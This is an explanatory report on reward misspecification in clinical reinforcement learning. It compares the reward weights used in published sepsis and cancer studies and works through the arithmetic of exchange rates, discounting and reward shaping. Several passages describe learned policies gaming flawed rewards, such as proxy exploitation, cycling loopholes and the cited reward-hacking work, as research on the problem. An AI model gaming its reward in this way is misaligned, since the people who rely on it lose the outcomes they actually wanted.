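# Reward misspecification in clinical reinforcement learning: how numbers set for death, cure and side effects shape learned treatment policies

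## How a learning system is told what a good outcome is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program tries out actions, or studies records of other people's actions, and works out which choices lead to the highest total score over time. Many medical problems also involve a series of decisions, where each choice affects which choices make sense next. A doctor treating sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) adjusts fluids and drugs hour by hour, and an oncologist sets a chemotherapy dose every few weeks. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to both, as well as to mechanical ventilation, epilepsy and insulin dosing, though most of the results remain far from routine care, as Yunfan Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

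In most of these studies a person, not the program, decides how many points to assign to a cure or a death and how many to subtract for a month of severe side effects.

### A patient on monthly chemotherapy

*Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) simulates a trial in which each cancer patient receives six months of treatment. At the start of every month, someone picks a dose between 0 (no drug) and 1 (the highest acceptable dose). The higher the dose, the more the tumour shrinks and the sicker the patient gets.

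The *state* is the information the program has about the patient when it picks a dose. Here it consists of two numbers, one for toxicity and one for tumour size. The *action* is the dose. A month later the program receives a *reward*, which Barto defines in *Reinforcement Learning* as a real number. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number, and an outcome's *reward weight* is the number attached to it (Zhao and colleagues gave death a weight of −60). A *terminal reward* comes once, at the end of a patient's course, usually for survival or death, while an *intermediate reward* comes earlier, for example when the tumour shrinks.

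Adding up a patient's rewards gives the *return*:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9 and monthly steps, a cure six months away counts for 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of a cure today. The penalty for a death shrinks in the same way, so a low discount factor gives late deaths little weight. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1, which counts every month equally.

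A *policy* is a rule that maps the patient's state to a treatment, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest average return. One simulated patient began with a toxicity of 0.30 and a tumour of size 1.05. The learned policy gave doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, and the tumour vanished in the third month. The doses then dropped to 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. In this simulation a tumour that reaches zero never comes back, so more drug could only have added toxicity.

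### One step of Q-learning

The program chooses a dose using the *Q-function*, which gives the long-run value of each dose in each patient state. Q(s, a) is the average return for a patient in state s who receives dose a now and the best available doses from then on. If the Q-function is correct, the best policy is to pick the dose with the highest value for the patient's current state.

Q-learning is a procedure for estimating these values from experience. It starts with guesses and corrects them one treatment step at a time. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the standard update:

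Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

r is the reward that followed the dose, s′ is the patient's state a month later, and the "max" picks the best dose a′ in the new state. The *learning rate* α sets how much a single observation changes the estimate.

In an invented example with only two doses, full and low, the program's current estimate for a full dose in the patient's present state is 4 points. The patient gets the full dose, the tumour shrinks, and the reward function gives 5 points for that. In the new state, the program's estimates are 3 for a full dose and 7 for a low dose, so it uses the higher one, 7, as the value of what follows. With γ = 1, this result implies a value of 5 + 7 = 12 points for the first full dose, which is 8 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the program adds a tenth of that difference, raising the estimate from 4 to 4.8.

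Now suppose the patient dies during that month and the reward function scores death at −50. There are no further months to add, so this outcome gives a value of −50, which is 54 below the old estimate of 4. The update lowers the estimate to −1.4. Over many patients, the estimate settles near an average of the good months and the fatal ones. The −50 is the program's only information about how bad death is.

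Q-learning converges on the correct values if the program encounters every dose in every state infinitely many times. No clinical dataset comes close to that. Toxicity and tumour size also vary continuously, so a finite table can't hold a value for every state. Zhao and colleagues instead fitted a regression for each month, working backwards from the last, which let the program estimate values for patients who weren't in the data. The reward enters the calculation in the same place as it does with a table.

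### Simulated patients and hospital records

In a simulator, the program can give a full dose to a patient who is already very sick, observe a death, and learn from it without hurting anyone. Zhao and colleagues generated 1,000 virtual patients with randomly chosen doses, so their data covered both good and bad treatment. But the patients follow invented equations, which in this case described a generic, plausible cancer rather than a particular disease.

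*Offline reinforcement learning* learns from records of past treatment, without trying treatments on patients. If no oncologist withheld the drug from a patient with a large tumour, the records don't show what happens when it is withheld, and the program has to extrapolate. Riachi and colleagues describe how learned Q-functions tend to overestimate the return of these unseen choices. Doctors also treat sicker patients differently. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill sepsis patients who get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse, so a careless analysis would attribute their worse outcomes to the fluids.

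A new policy is also hard to evaluate from records, because nobody has ever followed it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the average return patients would have had under the new policy, using records of patients whom doctors treated in some other way. One common approach gives extra weight to patients whose treatment happens to match the new policy. Suppose doctors gave a full dose to half the patients in some state, and the new policy always gives it. Each patient who received the full dose then counts twice, and the others get zero weight. After six monthly choices like this, only one patient in 64 matches throughout, and that patient counts 64 times, so these estimates can be fragile. The estimated return is measured in points, under whatever reward function the researchers wrote.

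### Why medicine has no score of its own

A program that learns a video game can maximise the score built into the game. Medicine instead has several separate outcomes, including death, cure, toxicity and time in hospital. Doctors measure these in lives, scan results, symptom grades and days, and there is no standard way to convert one measure into another.

The algorithm needs the conversion anyway, because its update takes a "max". If a full dose is expected to shrink the tumour more than a low dose but cause worse toxicity, there is no maximum until someone decides how much toxicity a given reduction in tumour size is worth. A researcher can keep the outcomes separate, but then, as Riachi and colleagues explain, there is a set of *Pareto-optimal* policies instead of a single best one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one outcome without doing worse on another,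 so someone still has to choose from the set.

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly assumed that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not help to choose the reward function. Some reward function may capture what a cancer patient wants, but it can still be very unclear which one.

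A program rewarded only for survival learns slowly, because it gets one result per patient, at the end, and has to work out which of the six doses deserves the credit. Researchers therefore add outcomes that appear sooner or more often, and each one needs a weight. Yunfan Zhao argues that these weights contain judgments about timing, severity and trade-offs, and that if small changes in them produce a very different policy, the result shows a problem with the specification and doesn't identify the best policy. He also warns against using a large penalty to represent something that must never happen. This follows from the arithmetic, since a large enough chance of benefit will outweigh any finite penalty.

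### Three ways for a reward function to be wrong

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the written reward function and what patients and clinicians want from treatment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey about language models, gives a more formal definition, in which misspecification occurs whenever the written reward fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference.

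That definition needs some care in medicine, because treatments are gambles. Any sane reward function ranks cure above death, and this is not enough. Suppose that a full dose cures 50 patients in 100 and kills 10, while a low dose cures 20 and kills 2. (These are invented numbers again.) With a cure at +10 and a death at −30, the full dose averages 2.0 points per patient and the low dose 1.4. With death at −50, the full dose averages 0 and the low dose 1.0. The better treatment changes, and the switch comes when death costs 37.5 points. Both reward functions put the outcomes in the same order, and they disagree about which treatment to give. So the order that has to come out right is the order of policies, with all their risks, and this depends on the distances between the numbers. (Doubling every number, on the other hand, changes nothing.)

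The form of misspecification in that example is *wrong relative weights*, where the reward function includes the right outcomes but weights them incorrectly against each other.

*Leaving out an outcome* is a different mistake. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward for survival alone does not account for length of stay or cost. The chemotherapy simulation did not distinguish temporary from permanent toxicity, so its reward function could not penalize permanent damage more heavily. An omission is mathematically the same as a weight of zero, but it is harder to catch in practice because a researcher who tests a range of weights will only vary the ones already in the formula.

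The remaining form is *a proxy that departs from the outcome it stands for*. Gottesman and colleagues imagine a program rewarded only for hitting blood pressure targets. Vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels, reliably raise blood pressure, so the program could learn to give them in doses that do long-term harm. Time in hospital is another tempting proxy because healthy patients go home sooner, but so do patients discharged too early. According to Riachi and colleagues, a program that also decides which blood tests to order, and loses points when the results are bad, may learn to order fewer tests.

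Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify faulty rewards a little differently. Their three categories are wrong weights, reward functions that capture a goal through the wrong quantities (which includes some omissions as well as proxies), and rewards that measure the right thing in only part of the relevant domain. They built nine faulty reward functions in four simulated settings, trained programs on them, and scored the resulting policies with the reward they had designated as the true one. In one setting, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, the program was rewarded for lowering a medical measure of blood sugar risk, and larger neural networks lowered the risk further by giving more insulin. The designated true reward was the patient's expected bill. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more.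 Many patients would gladly pay the difference, and for them the reward for lowering risk was not misspecified, because misspecification depends on whose goals the reward is supposed to express.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, but in only one of the four where Pan and colleagues used wrong weights. Four cases are too few to conclude that weights matter less than the other two forms, and the researchers chose how far off each weight would be. One of the three harmless wrong-weight cases, in an Atari game, also became harmful when the program trained for longer.

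A bad policy does not prove that the reward function is bad. Riachi and colleagues discuss a sepsis program, built by Raghu and colleagues, that lost points for high organ failure scores. This reward had a clinical rationale, but the program ended up recommending less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. One explanation is that doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, so the records paired aggressive treatment with high scores and contained no examples of what happens without it, and the program could not learn from them that undertreatment is worse.

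The rest of this report is mainly about wrong relative weights. Better measurement can, in principle, replace a poor proxy or add a missing outcome. But a hospital that recorded every death, cure and side effect perfectly would still have to decide how many points each is worth.

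## The numbers in published studies and the reasons given for them

Sepsis researchers have scored survival and death at +100 and −100, at +15 and −15, at +25 and −25, and at +1 and 0. At least three of these scales come from studies of the same database, MIMIC-III, which holds intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. Depending on what else the reward function contains, some of these differences have no effect on the learned policy, while others change how much organ failure counts relative to death.

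### Death as the only outcome

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used records of 17,083 admissions. Every four hours, the program picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor dose. It receives +100 at the end if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and no reward before then. The researchers left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival.

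The paper gives no reason for choosing 100, and none is really needed. With two outcomes and a discount factor of 1, the average return depends only on the survival rate, so any pair of numbers that ranks survival above death leads to the same policy. The choice only affects how the results look. In a second group of hospitals, the estimated returns were 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the program's. Although they look like percentages, these returns would correspond, without discounting, to survival rates of about 78% and 92%.

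Komorowski and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.99 and explain that this puts nearly as much importance on late deaths as on early ones. A 72-hour record has 18 four-hour steps, and 0.99¹⁸ is about 0.83, so at the start of treatment a death three days away is penalized by about 83 points instead of 100.

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, turned the same problem into a simulated benchmark for comparing algorithms. They raised the discount factor to 1, to put survival ahead of speed, and scored survival at +1 and death at 0. The average return therefore equals the probability of survival, which is 0.78 when treatments are chosen at random and 0.88 under the best possible policy. The best policy also takes longer (11.0 steps on average, against 9.5 for random treatment), so discounting would penalize it, although a factor of 0.99 is too mild to make the random policy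 score higher.

A more important choice is which deaths to count. Among the MIMIC-III patients in the Komorowski study, 7.4% died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital, and 18.9% died within 90 days. Counting all deaths within 90 days, instead of only those in intensive care, changes the reward from +100 to −100 for roughly one admission in nine.

Komorowski and colleagues used deaths within 90 days where they had that data and deaths in hospital where they didn't. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, argue for counting only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They reason that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a bad idea. This is a fair point about what a program can learn from noisy data. But few patients would call their treatment a success if they left intensive care alive and died a month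 later, and the treatment itself may have caused some of these later deaths.

### Adding organ failure and lactate

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, gave +15 for surviving the stay in intensive care and −15 for dying. They also added an intermediate reward every four hours, which is the sum of three terms:

- −0.025 if the patient's organ failure score is above zero and hasn't changed
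- −0.125 × (change in organ failure score)
- −2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The organ failure score is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which runs from 0 to 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The tanh function maps any change in lactate to a value between −1 and 1, so lactate can add or subtract at most 2 points in one step.

Raghu and colleagues say they wanted the intermediate rewards to be too small to outweigh the terminal one. Their formula still contains an *exchange rate*, meaning the number of extra benefits that count as much as one extra death. Ignoring discounting, survival and death are 30 reward points apart, so one death is worth 240 one-point improvements in SOFA. It is also worth about 20 one-unit drops in lactate, because each earns 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.5 points. A one-unit drop in lactate therefore counts about as much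 as a 12-point improvement in SOFA, which is half the scale. The paper gives no clinical argument for this ratio, which may just be a by-product of capping the lactate term.

The cap also works only step by step. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The jump costs 2.0 points and the four drops earn 6.1, so the program comes out about 4 points ahead with the patient's lactate back where it started. That is worth as much as a 14-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. A program probably can't steer lactate this precisely, but nobody would have chosen to reward it for doing so. (One standard method, potential-based shaping, rules out this kind of loophole.)

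Raghu and colleagues describe their formula as penalising high SOFA scores, but it applies the same penalty of 0.025 per step to a patient whose score stays at 20 as to one whose score stays at 2.

*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds its sepsis reward from SOFA, because the score suits a sequence of treatments better than the final outcome alone. It notes that the clinical definition grades the cardiovascular part of SOFA by vasopressor dose. A higher dose can therefore raise the score and lose the program points, whatever the drug does for the patient. The death-only program of Komorowski and colleagues recommended vasopressors 30% of the time in hospitals where doctors gave them 17% of the time, whereas the program of Raghu and colleagues prescribed them sparingly. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to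 the reward, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if a SOFA-based reward discouraged vasopressor use.

*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same two measures with different weights. Survival and death in intensive care score +25 and −25, a one-point rise in SOFA subtracts 1 point, and each step subtracts a further 0.1 for every point of SOFA. One death is therefore worth at most 50 one-point improvements in SOFA, compared with 240 under the other weights, so the two reward functions for sepsis differ about five-fold in how they weigh death against organ failure.

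*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) extends the formula to train a language model to treat simulated sepsis patients. It keeps the ±15 and the three-part structure, then subtracts 10 points for each violation of sepsis guidelines and 5 for failing to reach a final decision in time. Three guideline violations thus lower the reward by 30 points, the same as the difference between survival and death. For stable training, the paper then multiplies the total by 0.1 and limits it to between −2 and +2, which shifts the weights again. Before the intermediate terms, a death with one violation totals −25, which scales to −2.5 and is cut off at −2, so the limit removes half of the guideline penalty when the patient dies.

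### A drug penalty and a radiation dose

In *Precision medicine as a control problem*, Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018) used a simulation of the immune system instead of hospital records. Their program raises or lowers 12 cytokines, the signalling proteins that immune cells use, to help a simulated sepsis patient recover. Recovery earns +250 and death −250. At all other steps, the program earns 100 times the reduction in tissue damage and loses 1 point for each unit of drug action. The drug penalty accounts for the side effects of real drugs, which the simulator leaves out.

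Petersen and colleagues wanted recovery or death to dominate the reward, so they chose weights that kept each of the other terms about a hundred times smaller. That ratio holds for a single step, but later in training an episode lasted roughly 500 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99. At the start of treatment, a 250-point reward at the end of such an episode is worth only 1.6 points, and the gap between recovery and death shrinks to about 3 points. A drug penalty of 1 point per step adds up to nearly 100 points after the same discounting, about thirty times that gap.

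Even so, the learned policy reduced mortality in the simulator from 46% to 0.8% across 500 types of patient, probably because the damage term rewarded intermediate progress.

Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, left death out of the reward altogether. ARCliDS recommends how to adjust the daily radiation dose partway through treatment for lung or liver cancer. It predicts two probabilities for each possible dose, that the radiation will control the tumour and that it will damage normal tissue, and combines them like this:

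reward = P(control) × (1 − P(complication))

The stated reason for this formula is that it is highest when control is certain and complications are impossible. Many other formulas also peak there but differ everywhere else. This one gives zero both to a controlled tumour with a complication and to an uncontrolled tumour, and many patients would disagree with scoring them equally.

Niraula and colleagues then add a bonus of 1 point if control is above 50% and complications are below 50%. The bonus is 2 points instead if the dose meets a stricter goal, which for lung cancer is control above 70% and complications below 17.2%. The basic formula never exceeds 1, so the bonuses often decide the dose. For a lung cancer patient, a dose with 95% control and 18% complications scores 1.78, while a dose with 71% control and 17% complications scores 2.59. The program would choose the second, giving up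 24 percentage points of tumour control to avoid 1 percentage point of complications.

For liver cancer, the stricter goal was control above 90% and complications below 25%. The program failed to meet it, so the researchers fell back on the 50% thresholds for both. They reasonably blame the data, since only one liver patient in the dataset had a tumour that radiation failed to control. But they relaxed the goal because of what the program could achieve, not because patients' views of the trade-off had changed.

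### The numbers side by side

| Study | Disease | Death | Survival or cure | Other terms and discount factor (γ) | Reason given for the sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komorowski and colleagues | Sepsis | −100 | +100 | No other terms; γ = 0.99 | None for ±100; γ makes late deaths count nearly as much as early ones |
| Raghu and colleagues | Sepsis | −15 | +15 | SOFA unchanged −0.025, SOFA rise −0.125, lactate −2 | Trial of several values; intermediate terms should stay small |
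| *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* | Sepsis | −25 | +25 | SOFA level −0.1, SOFA rise −1, lactate −2 | Trial of several values |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Sepsis (simulated) | 0 | +1 | No other terms; γ = 1 | Return equals the chance of survival |
| *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* | Sepsis (simulated) | −15 | +15 | SOFA and lactate terms, guideline violation −10, no final decision −5 | Earlier formula for the intermediate terms; rescaling for stable training |
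| Xu and colleagues, comparison reward | Sepsis, ventilation, dialysis | −100 | +100 | No other terms | Earlier papers |
| Petersen and colleagues | Sepsis (simulated) | −250 | +250 | 100 × fall in damage, −1 × drug action; γ = 0.99 | Recovery or death should dominate |
| Niraula and colleagues | Lung and liver cancer | Not included | No separate value | P(control) × (1 − P(complication)), bonus of 1 or 2; single decision, so no discounting | Peak at control without complications; goals for the patient population |

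### What the reasons explain

These papers give clinical reasons throughout, but nearly all of them are about which outcomes to include and whether each one is good or bad. For example, a sepsis reward includes lactate because it signals a shortage of oxygen. That explains why the weight on lactate is negative, but not why it is -2 rather than -0.5.

*medDreamer* (2025), a program for sepsis and mechanical ventilation, attributes the values of both its intermediate reward weights for sepsis and its terminal reward to clinicians. Clinical judgment is a better basis for these numbers than a programmer's guess, but the quality of the answer depends on the question clinicians were asked, and medical training doesn't prepare anyone to say how many points to deduct for a unit of lactate.

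Researchers choose other numbers to help the computation. Neural networks can train badly when rewards are very large or uneven, so researchers shrink them, which is harmless if every term shrinks by the same factor. Keeping the intermediate terms small relative to death is a choice about exchange rates, and it only sets an upper limit on the size of those terms. Either 240 or 2,400 SOFA points per death would satisfy it.

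Some studies copy their numbers from earlier work. Xu and colleagues took ±100 from studies of sepsis and ventilation because they found no such reward for dialysis. Their comparison reward has no other terms, so this does little damage. Copying the formula of Raghu and colleagues is riskier because it also copies the 12-to-1 ratio between lactate and SOFA. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) repeats both the formula and its justification almost word for word. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adopts the same weights and the ±15, but its outcome is survival at 90 days, whereas the 15 originally stood for surviving intensive care.

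Xu and colleagues call the choice of weights in this field "largely ad-hoc". Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, describe cancer treatment programs that receive points for tumour response or cure and lose them for toxicity, much like the chemotherapy simulation that scored death at −60. They found that, with a few exceptions, researchers had not published their data or code, which makes it hard for anyone else to rerun the studies with different weights.

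### Why a sensible-looking policy doesn't justify its weights

Raghu and colleagues write that they "experimented with multiple parameters" before settling on their weights, and the 2022 sepsis paper has nearly the same phrase. Neither explanation includes the result that made the researchers stop experimenting. Researchers can easily be tempted to stop when the policy looks like something a doctor would do.

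Researchers who adjust the weights until the policy resembles current practice, then cite the resemblance as evidence that the weights are right, are reasoning in a circle. They would have kept adjusting until they found a resemblance, so finding one is weak evidence that the weights match what patients want. This method also defeats much of the purpose of the research, which was to find out whether current practice could be better.

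Even if current practice is perfect, reward functions that reproduce it in one group of patients can lead to different treatments in another. In the earlier invented example of a full and a low dose, the low dose scores higher whenever the penalty for a death exceeds 37.5 points. If good oncologists give the low dose, one researcher might stop tuning at −50 and another at −70, and both policies would match the oncologists' choice. If the full dose kills only 7 patients in 100 instead of 10 in a second, sturdier group, and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to 60 points. The first researcher's policy then gives the full dose, while the second's still gives the low one.

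Tuning the reward weights can also hide mistakes that have nothing to do with the reward. When Raghu and colleagues found that their program treated the sickest patients differently from doctors, they suspected a shortage of data and advised against relying on the program for those patients. If they had adjusted the weights until the disagreement went away, they would have lost the sign that something was wrong.

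Researchers should still pay attention to strange recommendations, because they can prompt a search for a specific fault, such as missing data. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) have clinicians examine cases where the model recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment, and use the findings to revise the study design.

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, go further and explicitly require closeness to past treatment. Their method accepts a reward function only if the resulting policies don't perform too differently from past treatment and the records allow a confident evaluation. This is a sensible safeguard against dangerous policies, but it doesn't show which reward function patients would choose, and it could exclude the right one if past treatment was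 poor.

A check on a reward function avoids circularity when it uses a measure that wasn't used to tune the function. Petersen and colleagues judged their policy by simulated deaths instead of by its return, so a reward function that led to more deaths would have failed. This check can't assess their drug penalty, because the simulator doesn't model side effects.

### Reward design as research in its own right

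In their position paper *Reward the Reward Designer*, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup (2025) argue that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data that unfold over time. They note that in healthcare, people have to craft, validate and interpret the reward. They draw practical guidelines from case studies and call for a research culture in which scientists benchmark and publish reward functions and get credit for them as contributions in their own right.

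The published studies support at least the case for publishing the reward weights. If a paper listed every set of weights tried and the policy each one produced, readers could see how much depended on the final choice and could detect the kind of tuning described above.

Benchmarking reward functions is harder because the benchmark needs its own standard. *ICU-Sepsis* fixes the reward and compares algorithms, so it can't rank rewards. Xu and colleagues rank them partly by how well a reward function's totals track a reference score for each patient. That score also relies on a chosen trade-off between survival and a stable SOFA. It gives 1 point for survival and up to 1 point for the share of time that SOFA stays close to its starting value. A patient who dies after a perfectly steady stay can therefore score the same as a survivor whose SOFA moved away from its starting value immediately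 and never returned.

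## What theory says about changing the numbers

Multiplying every number in a reward function by the same positive amount leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) starts from this fact, already known in utility theory, and works out which other changes preserve the optimal policy. In clinical problems, the answer depends mostly on how many outcomes the reward function scores and whether some patients' courses last longer than others.

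### Survival and death alone

With two possible endings, no discounting and no intermediate reward, the average return of any policy is

value = r(death) + [r(survival) − r(death)] × P(survival)

where r is the reward weight of an outcome and P(survival) is the share of patients who survive under the policy. Suppose 80% of patients survive under one policy and 90% under another. With weights of ±15 the two policies score 9 and 12, with ±100 they score 60 and 80, and with 1 for survival and 0 for death they score 0.8 and 0.9. The second policy wins each time, because the weights only set where the scale starts and how long it is.

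This stops being true once the formula contains any other term. Replacing ±15 with ±100 in the sepsis reward of Raghu and colleagues, while leaving the organ failure penalty alone, would make one death count as much as 1,600 points of organ failure instead of 240.

### The break-even point between cure and death

Cancer treatment has at least one more ending, in which the patient is alive but not cured. Score that ending 0, a cure +C and a death −D. The average return is then C × P(cure) − D × P(death), and an aggressive treatment scores higher than a mild one when

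extra cures × C > extra deaths × D

Here the extra cures and extra deaths are differences in probability between the two treatments. In an invented example, the aggressive treatment cures 40% of patients and kills 10%, while the mild one cures 20% and kills 4%. The aggressive treatment produces 20 extra cures and 6 extra deaths per 100 patients. With C = 15, the extra cures add 0.20 × 15 = 3 points per patient. The extra deaths subtract 0.06 × D points, which is also 3 when D = 50.

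| Treatment | Cure | Death | Return at D = 40 | Return at D = 50 | Return at D = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 40% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mild | 20% | 4% | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The ratio D/C is the number of extra cures needed to offset one extra death in the reward function. At D = 60 it is 60/15, or four. The aggressive treatment produces only 20/6, or about 3.3, extra cures per extra death, so it has the lower expected reward. At D = 40 the ratio falls to about 2.7, and the aggressive treatment has the higher expected reward.

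Three endings have three reward weights, but adding the same constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which policy is best. Only one number therefore matters, the exchange rate. Each further ending, such as a cure with permanent nerve damage, adds another number that someone has to choose.

The score of 0 for patients who are alive but not cured is also one of these weights, though it is easy to overlook. If a researcher raises it to 5 but keeps cure at +15 and death at −60, a cure is only 10 points better than living with the disease, and a death is 65 points worse. The exchange rate then rises from 4 to 6.5 cures per death.

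When D = 50, the two treatments have the same return, but more than twice as many patients die under one of them. A researcher who compares policies only by their returns can therefore miss a large difference in deaths, especially when D is near 50.

Real patients also differ in their odds, so raising D from 60 to 75 in this example only affects patients for whom the aggressive treatment offers between four and five extra cures per extra death. The policy stays the same if the data contain no such patients, but changes for many patients if they are common. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) warn in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy, and this is one way that can happen.

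The break-even rule applies to a whole course of treatment as well as to a single choice. For a whole course, it uses the outcome probabilities under each complete policy, including policies that start with mild treatment and switch to aggressive treatment if the tumour grows.

### Discounting puts a price on time

With a discount factor of 0.99 per four-hour step, the penalty for a death after 30 steps (five days) is 74% of the penalty for an immediate death. If death scores −100 and survival scores 0, a program can therefore improve its return by postponing deaths. A policy under which 20% of patients die immediately has a return of −20. If 26% die, but only after five days, the return is −19.2, which is slightly better despite six more deaths per 100 patients.

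Rewarding only survival has the opposite problem, because an early discharge is worth more than a late one. Suppose one policy saves 90% of patients and takes 30 steps, while another saves 80% and takes 10. For simplicity, assume that deaths happen at the same step as discharges.

| Survival / death | 90% survive, 30 steps | 80% survive, 10 steps | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 / 0 | 66.6 | 72.4 | 80% survive |
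| +100 / −100 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 90% survive |
| 0 / −100 | −7.4 | −18.1 | 90% survive |

Without discounting, all three pairs of weights lead to the same policy. With discounting, the three pairs are different reward functions, and the pair that rewards only survival leads to the policy with twice as many deaths. Under the symmetric pair, if a patient's chance of survival is fixed, the return is higher for a shorter course when that chance is above 50% and for a longer course when it is below 50%.

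The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of each time step. A factor of 0.99 applied every hour, instead of every four hours, would reduce the penalty for a death five days away to 30% of its full value. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) used hourly steps with a factor of 0.999, which leaves 89% of the penalty. Two sepsis studies that report the same discount factor may therefore penalize late deaths quite differently if their step lengths differ.

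Nanayakkara also proposes a way to give the discount a medical meaning. The program receives 1 point when a patient leaves intensive care alive and nothing otherwise. Instead of using a fixed discount factor, it multiplies the value of the next state by the patient's chance of surviving the coming step, which a separate model estimates. If the estimates are right, the resulting value is the probability of surviving the stay, whatever its length. The method has a convergence guarantee like Q-learning's, as long as the chance of dying in each step never falls below some positive minimum.

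### A constant added at every step

Adding a constant c to every step's reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a problem that never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's return. But hospital stays and courses of chemotherapy do end, and policies differ in how soon, so the constant adds more to some policies' returns than to others and can change their ranking.

In the cancer example with D = 60, the mild treatment scores 0.6 points higher than the aggressive one. Suppose the mild treatment lasts 10 months and the aggressive one 4. If a researcher subtracts 0.2 points per month to discourage long treatment, the mild treatment's return falls to −1.4 and the aggressive one's to −0.8. The policy then chooses the aggressive treatment, and the death rate rises from 4% to 10%. Any penalty above 0.1 points per month causes this switch. Adding points each month has the opposite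 effect, because a policy can then raise its score by keeping patients in treatment.

A researcher might introduce such a constant without thinking of it as a reward, for instance by subtracting the average reward from every step to centre the data.

A penalty at each step also shrinks the gap in total reward between survival and death, because a patient who dies stops incurring it. One of the sepsis rewards described earlier gives +25 for survival and −25 for death, and subtracts 0.1 at each step for every point of the organ failure score. A patient whose score stays at 10 loses 1 point of reward per step. After 50 steps, the penalties equal the gap between survival and death, so without discounting, a patient who survives after a longer stay gets a lower total reward than one who dies immediately. With four-hour steps this takes more than eight days, well beyond a 72-hour record, but the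 formula doesn't cap the total penalty.

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, found the same difficulty in general planning problems. A *dead end* is a state from which the goal can't be reached. They show that a state with a small chance of reaching the goal and a small cost for trying can have a higher expected cost than the penalty for a dead end. In their example the cost of trying grows with the penalty, so a larger penalty doesn't help. Their solution is to let the program accept the penalty and stop whenever continuing would cost at least as much. This makes sense in their example of someone deciding whether to fly to a concert. In a hospital, it would mean scoring a patient who could still survive as dead whenever the expected cost of continuing treatment was at least as high as the penalty for death.

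### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy alone

An intermediate reward meant only as a hint can become the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the work of Ng and colleagues, gives an example in which each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A move forward then gains 2 points and a move back loses only 1, so the program can gain points forever by moving back and forth without reaching the goal.

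Ng and colleagues solve this by charging for each move away exactly what the program earned for the move towards. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the patient or bicycle moves from state s to state s′, the program receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, let the potential be minus the patient's organ failure score (SOFA), with no discounting. A patient starts at 8, worsens to 11, improves to 6 and is then discharged. The extra rewards are −3 for the first change and +5 for the second. At discharge the potential becomes 0 by definition, which adds another 6, for a total of 8. A second patient also starts at 8, worsens to 20 and dies. The extra rewards are −12 for the worsening and +20 at death, which also total 8.

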